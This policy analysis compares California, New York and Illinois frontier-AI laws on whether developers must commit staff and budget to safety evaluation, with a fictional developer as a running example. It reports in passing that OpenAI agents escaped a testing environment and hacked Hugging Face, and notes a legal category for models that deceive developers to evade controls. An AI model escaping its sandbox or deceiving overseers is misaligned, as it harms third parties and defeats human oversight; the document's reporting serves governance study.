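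These figures do not prove a breach. Many companies and evaluators never disclosed how long testing lasted, so other evaluators may have had longer with the same models. A developer might also argue that a model was similar enough to its predecessor to need less testing.

Even the disclosed periods are hard to compare. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's system card listed 15 days for work that METR described as taking three weeks. The two figures match if OpenAI counted only working days.

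A short testing period can limit outside evaluation, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6. According to miclchen, Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, received its first version of the model 12 days before release. Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time, and it declined to give a formal assessment.

Late changes to a model's safeguards can cause a similar problem. UK AISI could not properly test whether GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI reported that its external red-teaming campaigns, in which outsiders try to defeat a model's safeguards, had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity ways around its cyber safeguards. OpenAI's system card has sections on cyber evaluations by three outside organisations, so counting evaluators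 alone would not have revealed the gap in UK AISI's testing.

eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI did not test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release to selected US organisations. The Code would not require UK AISI's involvement, because a Signatory can choose any qualified independent evaluator.

Developers have given evaluators more access to information in some recent work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating developers shared their most capable internal models, raw chains of thought and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* records that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions during the review.

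For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and raw chains of thought. Charnock and colleagues would still class this as black-box access, since METR did not receive the model's internals. METR's report lists what OpenAI provided but does not state the number of days, the number of staff or the computing budget. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but acknowledged that OpenAI could have blocked any that relied on non-public information. The Code lets evaluators describe their resources directly to the AI Office, which would be useful in such a case.

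Developers also supply some of the resources that outside evaluators use. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers measure model use. The number of tests an evaluator can run can therefore depend on the developer even when the evaluator takes no fee.

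All the periods in the table concern outside evaluators, who do only part of the testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company ran most of the model's evaluations in-house.

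## California's SB 53: internal governance without a resource duty

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, lists ten matters on which the framework must describe the company's approach:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practices
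2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model reaches them
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments
4. reviewing assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. revisiting and updating the framework
7. securing unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training
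8. detecting critical safety incidents and dealing with them
9. "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes"
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models

Only item 9, section 22757.12(a)(9), deals with how a company organises itself to do all this. It doesn't mention staff or budgets, but its wording is broad enough to include them, since a company can hardly ensure that assessments happen if nobody has time to do them. A company could satisfy it by publishing its staffing, or with a paragraph about a safety committee that meets every quarter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". New York's RAISE Act contains a similar list.

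The sections on frameworks, transparency reports and incidents set no minimum for staff, money or computing power, and they don't require a company to name a responsible officer. The closest provisions are the Act's whistleblower protections for "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer must give these employees an anonymous way to report dangers and violations, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. These duties keep the board informed but don't set a minimum number of covered employees.

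The Act requires expert staff only for CalCompute, a proposed state computing cluster, which must include the "necessary human expertise" to run the platform and support its users.

### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, went further than SB 53 in assigning responsibility. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required developers to designate "senior personnel" to ensure that employees and contractors followed the company's safety protocol. An outside auditor would have assessed the company's internal controls every year, including the "designation and empowerment" of those personnel.

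SB 1047's reference to "empowerment" is the closest that either it or SB 53 comes to a resource provision. An auditor assessing empowerment would have had good reason to ask whether the senior person could stop a launch and had enough staff to know when to. Like SB 53, however, SB 1047 set no staffing figure.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible people | Developer designates senior personnel | Framework describes "internal governance practices" |
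| Outside audit | Yearly, including internal controls | No duty; framework describes the use of third parties |
| Officer's signature | Chief technology officer, or someone more senior, signs a yearly compliance statement and explains how they verified it | None |
| Precision of the safety document | Objective and detailed enough for a third party to check compliance readily | No equivalent |
| Attorney General's access | Unredacted protocol and audit report on request | No express right; company keeps redacted information for five years |

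Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could also have compared the quality of the developer's protocol, and how well the developer carried it out, with those of other developers with comparably powerful models.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing the bill had little to do with its provisions on senior personnel and audits. In the passages that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, applied regardless of whether people used a system in high-risk settings, and was not based on empirical analysis.

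An earlier version of SB 53 brought back mandatory independent audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed them and several other provisions "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee. Its analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents and Anthropic as a supporter. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* describes SB 1047's audits as "politically rejected" and rates SB 53 "vague" on accountability, partly because it doesn't require audits.

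### How a published promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a voluntary statement about resources in that framework can become a legal duty. The same analysis therefore understates the law when it says that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions".

Suppose that Larkfield AI, a fictional large frontier developer, writes in its framework that at least 50 full-time employees will evaluate its models for catastrophic risk. It then moves 20 of them to a product team, leaving 30. SB 53 doesn't require Larkfield to employ any evaluators, but Larkfield is failing to comply with its own framework, and section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty for that failure.

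Reorganising in good faith would not be a defence for Larkfield on the statute's wording, because the good-faith exception applies only to the ban on materially false or misleading statements.

Larkfield could also violate that ban. In May, it releases a model and states in its transparency report that it "continues to meet all staffing commitments". To rely on the exception, Larkfield would have to show that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. If the report's author had checked a personnel database that still listed the 20 as evaluators, Larkfield might escape liability for the statement, though not for the missing staff. If the author had checked nothing, the statement might have been sincere, but Larkfield would struggle to show that it was reasonable.

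It also matters where a company makes its promise. If Larkfield had promised 50 evaluators only in a blog post, the duty to comply with the framework would not apply, but the ban on false statements would, because it covers what a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. A claim to have 50 evaluators would be false if Larkfield employed only 30, but a sincere statement that it planned to keep 50 probably would not count as false just because the company dropped the plan a year later.

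Vague promises are much harder to enforce. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded that it was "investing significantly more" resources to intervene faster on misaligned behaviour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). To show that such a statement was false, the Attorney General would need spending figures from before and after, and would then have to argue over what "significantly" means.

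Larkfield could also avoid a violation by amending the framework before it moves the staff. If the change is material, Larkfield must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public might not learn of the smaller team for several weeks.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Descriptions of the bill written before the September 2025 amendments lowered the maximum may give the earlier figure of $10 million. The statute doesn't specify whether a continuing staff shortage counts as one violation or many.

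If each of the 20 evaluators costs $400,000 a year, Larkfield has freed $8 million a year of labour for its products and risks a $1 million fine for a single violation. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a penalty that small would not make a firm carry out its plan. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, which exceeds $500 million. Bad publicity may deter Larkfield more than the fine.

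A cautious lawyer would advise Larkfield not to publish a staffing figure, because the company can't break a staffing promise it never made. SB 1047 would have made the figure harder to omit by requiring a protocol that a third party could readily check.

### Redaction and detection

Larkfield might instead try to redact the number. SB 53 allows redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit. A total headcount would be harder to defend as a trade secret than a list of who works on which unreleased model. Larkfield would presumably still have to honour a redacted number, because it would remain part of the framework, but outsiders could not hold the company to it.

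Even if the staffing figure is public, nobody outside Larkfield can count its evaluators to check it. The remaining 30 evaluators would know about the breach, and as covered employees they could report it to the Attorney General with protection against retaliation. Outside testers on contract would not be protected, because legislators removed contractors from the provision. The Attorney General's office also needs people who can assess such reports. In November 2025, Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

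### Transparency reports and confidential summaries

When a large frontier developer deploys a new frontier model, its transparency report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and other steps it took under its framework. If the developer has committed in its framework to a certain number of evaluators for each model, it might have to report on that commitment as one of those steps. Otherwise, it can describe the tests without saying how many people ran them or how long they had. The Act encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures.

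Large frontier developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. These are due every three months unless the developer informs the Office in writing of another reasonable schedule. A fixed interval would suit effort reporting better than a report at each release, because figures from different companies would cover similar periods. However, the summaries have no common format and need not mention resources.

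The assessments are also confidential. The Act exempts them from California's public records law and requires the Office to limit access to officials who need the information. An earlier version of the bill would have made them public. The Office does not have to publish a digest of the assessments, as its yearly anonymised report covers only critical safety incidents. It has to set up the channel developers use to submit them, so it could design a submission form, but the Act gives it no express power to demand staffing figures.

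In its findings, the legislature observes that not all developers report consistently and concludes that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers is required". The findings impose no duty, however, and no agency is charged with turning them into a reporting template. The Department of Technology must review the law by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Department can recommend to the legislature who should report, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company falls within the definitions. Its mandate does not cover what companies report or whether anyone can verify it.

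### Allegations and lawsuits since January 2026

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation of a breach in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. It claimed that OpenAI had failed to follow its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had classified as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. As in the Larkfield example, the claim relied on SB 53 making a company's published commitments binding. The Midas Project could publicise the alleged breach but could not sue for the penalty.

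The attack on Hugging Face did not trigger any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI later asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training. Three of the Act's four categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

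On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over this attack and similar incidents. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI gave misleading assurances about its monitoring and secure testing environments and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

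The state may have turned to these older laws because of their remedies. SB 53 provides only civil penalties for breaches of its rules on frameworks, reports and incidents, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That is far below SB 53's maximum penalty, though the total depends on how many violations the state can prove. The unfair competition law covers unlawful as well as deceptive practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it.

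The case also suggests that a staffing promise might be hard to investigate. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, and no court has yet ruled on the claims.

Four days before the state sued, a group of advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under the unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The groups want the companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

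## New York's RAISE Act: registration and the power to require more reporting

New York's RAISE Act uses the same size thresholds as California's SB 53 and requires frameworks to cover the same ten matters. Like SB 53, it sets no minimum for safety staff or budgets. But it creates a state office that decides what large frontier developers must file when they register, and that may consider further reporting requirements. Whether the office could ask for staffing or spending figures depends on the wording of sections 1428 and 1429.

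### How the bill lost its senior personnel

The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. An earlier print of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, had the strongest provisions on responsibility. A large developer would have had to adopt a written safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model, and the definition of a protocol required it to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". An independent auditor would have reviewed the company every year, including its "designation and empowerment" of these personnel, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required.

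Legislators dropped the audit requirement before they passed the bill, and it does not appear in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, a copy of section 1421 as first enacted. The clause on senior personnel appears to have remained until the amendment, since Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a legal summary, lists it among the contents of the protocol, but the summary wrongly presents the clause as part of the law that will apply from 2027.

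The amendment repealed and replaced the original article. Alex Bores introduced it in the Assembly on 6 January (New York State Assembly, 2026), and Andrew Gounardes introduced a companion bill, S8828, in the Senate two days later (New York State Senate, 2026). Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Counsel Stack gives the original effective date as 19 March, so the duty to name senior personnel may technically have applied for eight days.

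The three main sections have the same wording in the codified law as in the January bill. The codified texts are New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) for section 1421, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, and New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) for section 1429.

| Subject | Earlier Senate print | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
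|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible people | Protocol designates senior personnel | Same, according to Mondaq | Framework describes "internal governance practices"; company names three contacts |
| Outside audit | Yearly, including the empowerment of senior personnel | None | None; framework describes the use of third parties |
| Precision of the safety document | Developer or third party can readily check compliance | Specific enough for a ready check of compliance | Describes "in detail" how the company handles ten matters |
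| Test records | Detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests | Same | No equivalent |
| Employees who report dangers | Protected from retaliation, as are contractors | No section on employees | No section on employees |

A practitioner quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* sees "a lot of similarities" between the old protocol and the new framework, with more emphasis in the framework on assessing and mitigating risk. The changes matter for resources, though, because an official who doubted that a company had enough safety staff could have started with the senior person named in the protocol, but under the final law has to start with the company's own description of its governance.

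The section headings in the passed bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, show that legislators had already removed the section protecting employees, and the amendment did not restore it. The Act leaves other employment laws in place but, unlike SB 53, adds no protection for an evaluator who reports a broken staffing promise. Anyone may report a critical safety incident to the new office, but the Act's definition of an incident does not cover a shortage of evaluators.

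### What a description "in detail" requires

Section 1421(1) requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" the ten matters. Paragraph (i), on internal governance, has the same wording as the corresponding item in California's SB 53, but the introduction to SB 53's list requires only a description of how the developer approaches these matters. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the frameworks that the two laws require "identical", which is true of the topics but not of the description each law requires.

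Suppose Larkfield AI, the fictional developer from the discussion of SB 53, writes that a safety committee meets every quarter to oversee its framework. That might be enough in California, but a New York official could object that the sentence gives no detail about how Larkfield makes sure its evaluations take place. Larkfield might respond by listing the committee's members, explaining who can stop a launch and describing how managers report missed tests. This would describe its governance in detail but still wouldn't reveal how many people run the evaluations.

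The official would have a better case if Larkfield's committee approved the evaluation team's budget each year. That approval would be one of the company's governance practices, so a detailed description of those practices should include it. Even then, as under the EU Code, Larkfield could describe the approval procedure without giving the amount. If nobody at Larkfield reviewed the budget, there would be no procedure to describe.

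The extra words can still have legal consequences, because New York's Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large frontier developer fails to publish a "compliant document". Vagueness alone could therefore make a framework a violation. A lawyer who advised Larkfield to omit staffing figures, as in California, would also have to consider whether the framework was detailed enough.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If Larkfield committed two violations by moving 20 evaluators to a product team, it would face at most $4 million in penalties, while the move would free $8 million a year in labour for its products. As in California, private parties cannot sue under the Act.

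### The disclosure statement

Section 1428 prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement must give:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- the addresses of its main place of business and its New York offices
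- its owners: for a private company, everyone who holds at least 5%, and those who did in the past five years; for a public company, anyone who holds at least 50%
- a first, second and third contact person

The contacts are "responsible for receiving inquiries" from the office and other government bodies. They don't have to be senior or have any authority over safety, so a company could name three junior lawyers. Naming contacts gives officials someone to call, but it is not a substitute for the original requirement to name senior people responsible for compliance.

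The section also requires a developer to file the statement in the form that the office prescribes and to include "all the information required by the office". Read literally, this much broader phrase would make the four items a minimum and let the office add a question about safety staff to the form.

A developer could reply that the phrase refers only to those four items and the details needed to complete them. These items help the state identify a company, its owners and its representatives, whereas a count of biosecurity evaluators serves a different purpose. The developer could also point to section 1429, which deals specifically with additional reporting and would be of little use if the office could already demand anything through the registration form.

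The timing rules fit the developer's reading better. A company must renew the statement every two years, when ownership of the model changes, or when the information in the statement materially changes, whichever comes first. These intervals suit names and shareholdings. If the statement included staffing, a company might have to file again whenever it hired or lost a large group of evaluators, and two companies' figures could date from almost two years apart.

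The office could therefore ask for modest additions, such as the title of the executive in charge of the framework, with less legal risk than if it required a full staffing report. If it did ask for staffing figures, the public might be able to see them. The Act exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from New York's public records law but does not specifically exempt disclosure statements. General exemptions, such as those for trade secrets, could still apply.

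The department divides the cost of administering the Act among large frontier developers in "pro rata shares", but the section does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, computing power or something else. The payments cover officials and computer systems at the regulator, not developers' own safety work, so a company could pay its full share while employing no safety evaluators.

A developer that operates without a current statement, gives false information or pays late faces a civil penalty after notice and a hearing. The office can charge $1,000 a day while a developer fails to file the statement or correct false information, plus any assessment the developer owes. Daily penalties for a year's delay would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any developer large enough to be covered.

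### How far section 1429 reaches

Section 1429 lets the office adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed". The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would facilitate safety and transparency in keeping with the Act's purpose. The section's non-exhaustive examples are information after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office.

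The section does not mention staffing or spending, but its list of examples is expressly open-ended. In the Act's findings, the legislature, like California's, called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures", and a staffing report with the same format for all developers would serve that aim. Staffing also relates to a subject the Act already covers, because developers must describe the internal governance that ensures they carry out their frameworks, and that governance requires staff.

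Other evidence for a broad power is weaker. Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), described an office that would receive reports and "help facilitate transparency and safety". The firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the rulemaking authority "broad". Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, said that it "sets the stage for greater disclosure", according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. None of these statements mentions staffing, and Bores was celebrating the bill's signing, before lawmakers amended it.

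A developer could argue, however, that the examples limit the kind of information the office may request. Courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific items beside it. Here the items concern what happened in an incident, plans and protocols, and a framework the company has already written, whereas a report on salaries or computing budgets would require the company to collect new data and reveal how it allocates money. The words "but not limited to" weaken this argument, but a court could still hold that further requirements must resemble the examples.

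How similar staffing is to the listed examples depends partly on whether a comma is a mistake. The text refers to "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols", and the codified version keeps the comma. If the comma is correct, "sharing plans and protocols" is a separate example and could mean giving the office a company's safety plans, perhaps including its staffing plans. If the comma is a mistake, the phrase means plans for sharing information after an incident. The only examples would then be those incident plans and the frameworks, and staffing would be less similar to either.

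The bill's history also helps the developer. Legislators considered an audit of whether senior safety staff were properly empowered but removed it, and later removed the duty to designate those staff. A court might hesitate to let officials restore by rule what the legislature had removed. The amendment was also meant to align New York with California, which does not require staffing figures. The alignment is incomplete, however. Wiley describes parts of the final law as "a marked departure" from California's, and New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

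The broader reading is stronger for figures closely tied to the framework, such as the number of full-time-equivalent staff who carry out the assessments a developer has promised. Removing a duty to appoint senior staff does not imply that the state may never ask how many people do the work, and answering would not force the developer to reorganise. A demand for figures on all safety-related spending would be harder to defend, because much of that spending might have little connection with the catastrophic risks the Act covers.

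The same section gives the office power to adopt rules, so a developer would have a weak argument that the office may only "consider" new requirements, not impose them. There would also be little point in considering a requirement that the office could never adopt. However, the clause covers only reporting and publication, so the office might use it to require Larkfield to report that it has 12 evaluators, but not to hire more.

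The office could also use its power to implement the Act, by adopting a rule that a description of internal governance must cover staffing to count as "in detail". Because this rule would interpret an existing duty, it would depend less on how a court read the list of examples. A company would also have to put the staffing information in its published framework, with which it must comply. That would give companies more reason to challenge the rule, since a figure describing last year's team could be read as a promise to maintain it.

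### What the department had done by late 2026

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), holds these powers. DFS mainly regulates banks and insurers, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. Its cybersecurity rules already require a financial company's governing body to confirm that management has allocated sufficient resources to the company's cybersecurity programme. DFS therefore has experience with resource requirements, although this one applies to a different industry and sets a general standard without a staffing figure.

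In September 2026, Hochul named Marc Gilman deputy director for the RAISE Act. He was the office's first full-time hire, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. DFS staff with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and more full-time staff were due to join in the following weeks and months. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, says the state budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and a team to oversee compliance, and that officials had not specified how many people the office would eventually employ.

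Brookings expected SB 53 to cover five to eight companies. If the department recovered the whole $10.4 million equally from that many companies, each would pay between $1.3 million and $2.1 million, more than the maximum penalty for a first violation of the Act.

By mid-November, the state had opened a portal where large frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027. A state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that don't register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Hochul also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Its researchers could help officials judge whether a company's description of its internal governance is detailed enough, but they would still need information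 from the company to tell whether its evaluation team was large enough.

According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide written after the portal opened, companies must register by setting up access, confirming that the person filing has authority to act for the company, and submitting the required disclosures. The guide doesn't mention a question about safety staff or spending.

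DFS has also issued guidance on the summaries that large frontier developers must file about catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. A developer may propose another reasonable schedule, but the office has to agree to it, whereas in California the developer only has to inform the state. As in California, developers do not have to mention resources in the summaries.

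The compliance guide describes no proposed rule under section 1429 and no public comments on one. It reports that the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. The unit could pursue a company that broke a published staffing commitment, but DIGIT would be responsible for adopting any rule that required staffing figures.

DIGIT can also raise the subject in the annual report it must produce from January 2028. Unlike its California counterpart, this report must cover more than critical safety incidents and include any information the office considers relevant to frontier model safety and any changes it recommends to the Act. If the office doubted that section 1429 covered staffing, it could use the report to ask the legislature for an explicit power.

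## Illinois's SB 315: annual audits of frontier developers

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Most of its duties, including the ten topics a developer's framework must cover, follow the California and New York laws. It sets no minimum for safety staff or budgets, but auditors will see internal records that outsiders normally can't, so an audit might show how well a developer staffs and funds its safety work.

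### Which duties start in 2027 and which in 2028

As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only two duties start later. Some summaries give different dates. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the effective date. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before Pritzker signed the bill, lists transparency reports as starting in 2028 along with audits.

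| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| Disclosure statement and fees | 1 January 2027 |
| Transparency reports, incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | 1 January 2027, because the Act gives no separate date |
| Ban on false statements; whistleblower protections | 1 January 2027, for the same reason |
| Frontier AI framework | 1 January 2028 |
| Annual audit | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, if later |

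A large frontier developer must use its transparency reports to summarise the risk assessments it conducted under its framework, but Illinois doesn't require a framework until 2028. In 2027, a developer could summarise assessments conducted under the framework it already has for California.

### How the audit works

Section 10(d) requires a large frontier developer to retain a third party every year to audit its compliance with "the requirements of this Section". Law firms describe the scope differently. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* limits the audit to the framework requirements. The wording supports a scope between the two, because Section 10 covers frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal use and truthful statements,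 while incident reports, registration and whistleblower protections are in other sections.

The auditor needs no state licence but must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act doesn't require it to change auditors periodically, so an auditor that hopes to keep the work has a reason to be lenient.

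The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to review them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act doesn't expressly let the auditor interview staff. A proposal by Anthropic would go further by letting independent evaluators ask relevant questions and receive reasonable answers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The evaluators would also publish their own reviews and comment on whether the developer's redactions were appropriate.

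In Illinois, the auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and any recommendations
- a close examination of internal controls, which must cover the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel"
- the audit's methods, the nature of the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest
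- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, but the Act does not expressly give either office a right to it. Any unredacted copy that officials obtain is exempt from the state's public records law.

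A developer that fails to obtain the audit faces the same maximum penalties as under New York's law, including up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

### Whether the auditor can examine resources

The auditor must check whether a developer followed its own framework, assess its internal controls in detail, and examine whether it has put senior people in charge of implementation and empowered them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls the audit "relatively modest" because it verifies compliance with the developer's published framework and doesn't evaluate the adequacy of its safeguards. That describes the compliance check well but leaves out the assessment of internal controls.

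The Act doesn't tell the auditor to assess staff numbers, budgets or computing power. The best argument for including them rests on the word "empowerment". Latham & Watkins expects auditors to evaluate whether the responsible people have "the authority and resources" to do their jobs (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). This reading is sensible because a safety chief with the power to stop a launch will rarely know when to use it without staff to test the model. It would also make staffing records "reasonably necessary" for the audit, so the auditor could request them.

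But "resources" is the law firm's word. The legislature could easily have included it in the Act but did not. Another auditor could interpret empowerment as formal authority and confirm that the safety chief reports to the board, without examining the budget. The Act would support either approach, so auditors might examine different things at different developers.

The Act also doesn't require a developer to designate senior personnel. The developer's framework must describe "internal governance practices", as in California. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to designate senior personnel and auditors to assess whether those people were empowered, whereas Illinois adopted only the audit. If a developer has no senior person in charge, or has one with no staff, the auditor can criticise this in the report, but it isn't a violation unless the developer promised otherwise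 in its framework.

### A framework that promises no resources

Suppose Larkfield AI, the fictional developer from earlier sections, again promises 50 evaluators in its framework and then moves 20 of them to a product team. In Illinois, unlike in California, an auditor can compare the promise with Larkfield's personnel records. The auditor would have to describe the shortfall as a material deviation and explain why it happened. The Attorney General could then seek a penalty.

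Larkfield's lawyers respond by deleting the staffing number. The new framework requires only that a safety committee meet every quarter, and Larkfield cuts its team to five evaluators. The next auditor reads the minutes of four meetings and finds that Larkfield has done what it promised, because the framework no longer contains a staffing commitment to check the team against.

The small team might still come up in the audit in three ways:

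- **Missed tests.** If the framework promises particular tests and the five evaluators can't finish them, the auditor must report the deviation and its cause, and could recommend hiring more people. But the shortage would come to light only after it had caused a failure.
- **Internal controls.** The auditor could conclude that Larkfield's safety chief has too few staff to be empowered. This would be a criticism of Larkfield's controls, not a finding that it broke the law.
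- **Public statements.** Section 10 includes the same ban on false statements as SB 53. If Larkfield claims in a blog post that it still has 50 evaluators, an auditor checking compliance with the whole section would have reason to test the claim.

The audit therefore makes precise commitments easier to enforce, which gives developers another reason to avoid making them. NYU Stern notes that several AI companies already publish commitments too vague to audit meaningfully, such as a statement that the company "may also solicit external expert input", which a company can honor without ever seeking such input.

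Another risk for developers, according to Cooley, is that regulators and opponents in court could use an audit report as evidence. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before 2028. A trial could lead Larkfield to hire more evaluators, or to remove a promise it can't keep, before the required audits begin.

### What directors and the state must be told

Section 20 requires developers to provide the same anonymous reporting channel for safety employees as SB 53, with monthly updates to the person who made the report. Developers must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in them.

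Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents this channel as going beyond California's protections. An amendment to Illinois's general Whistleblower Act gives broader protection than the channel does, because it bars retaliation against any employee who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith. At Larkfield, it would protect a personnel manager who doesn't work on safety but knows how many evaluators have left.

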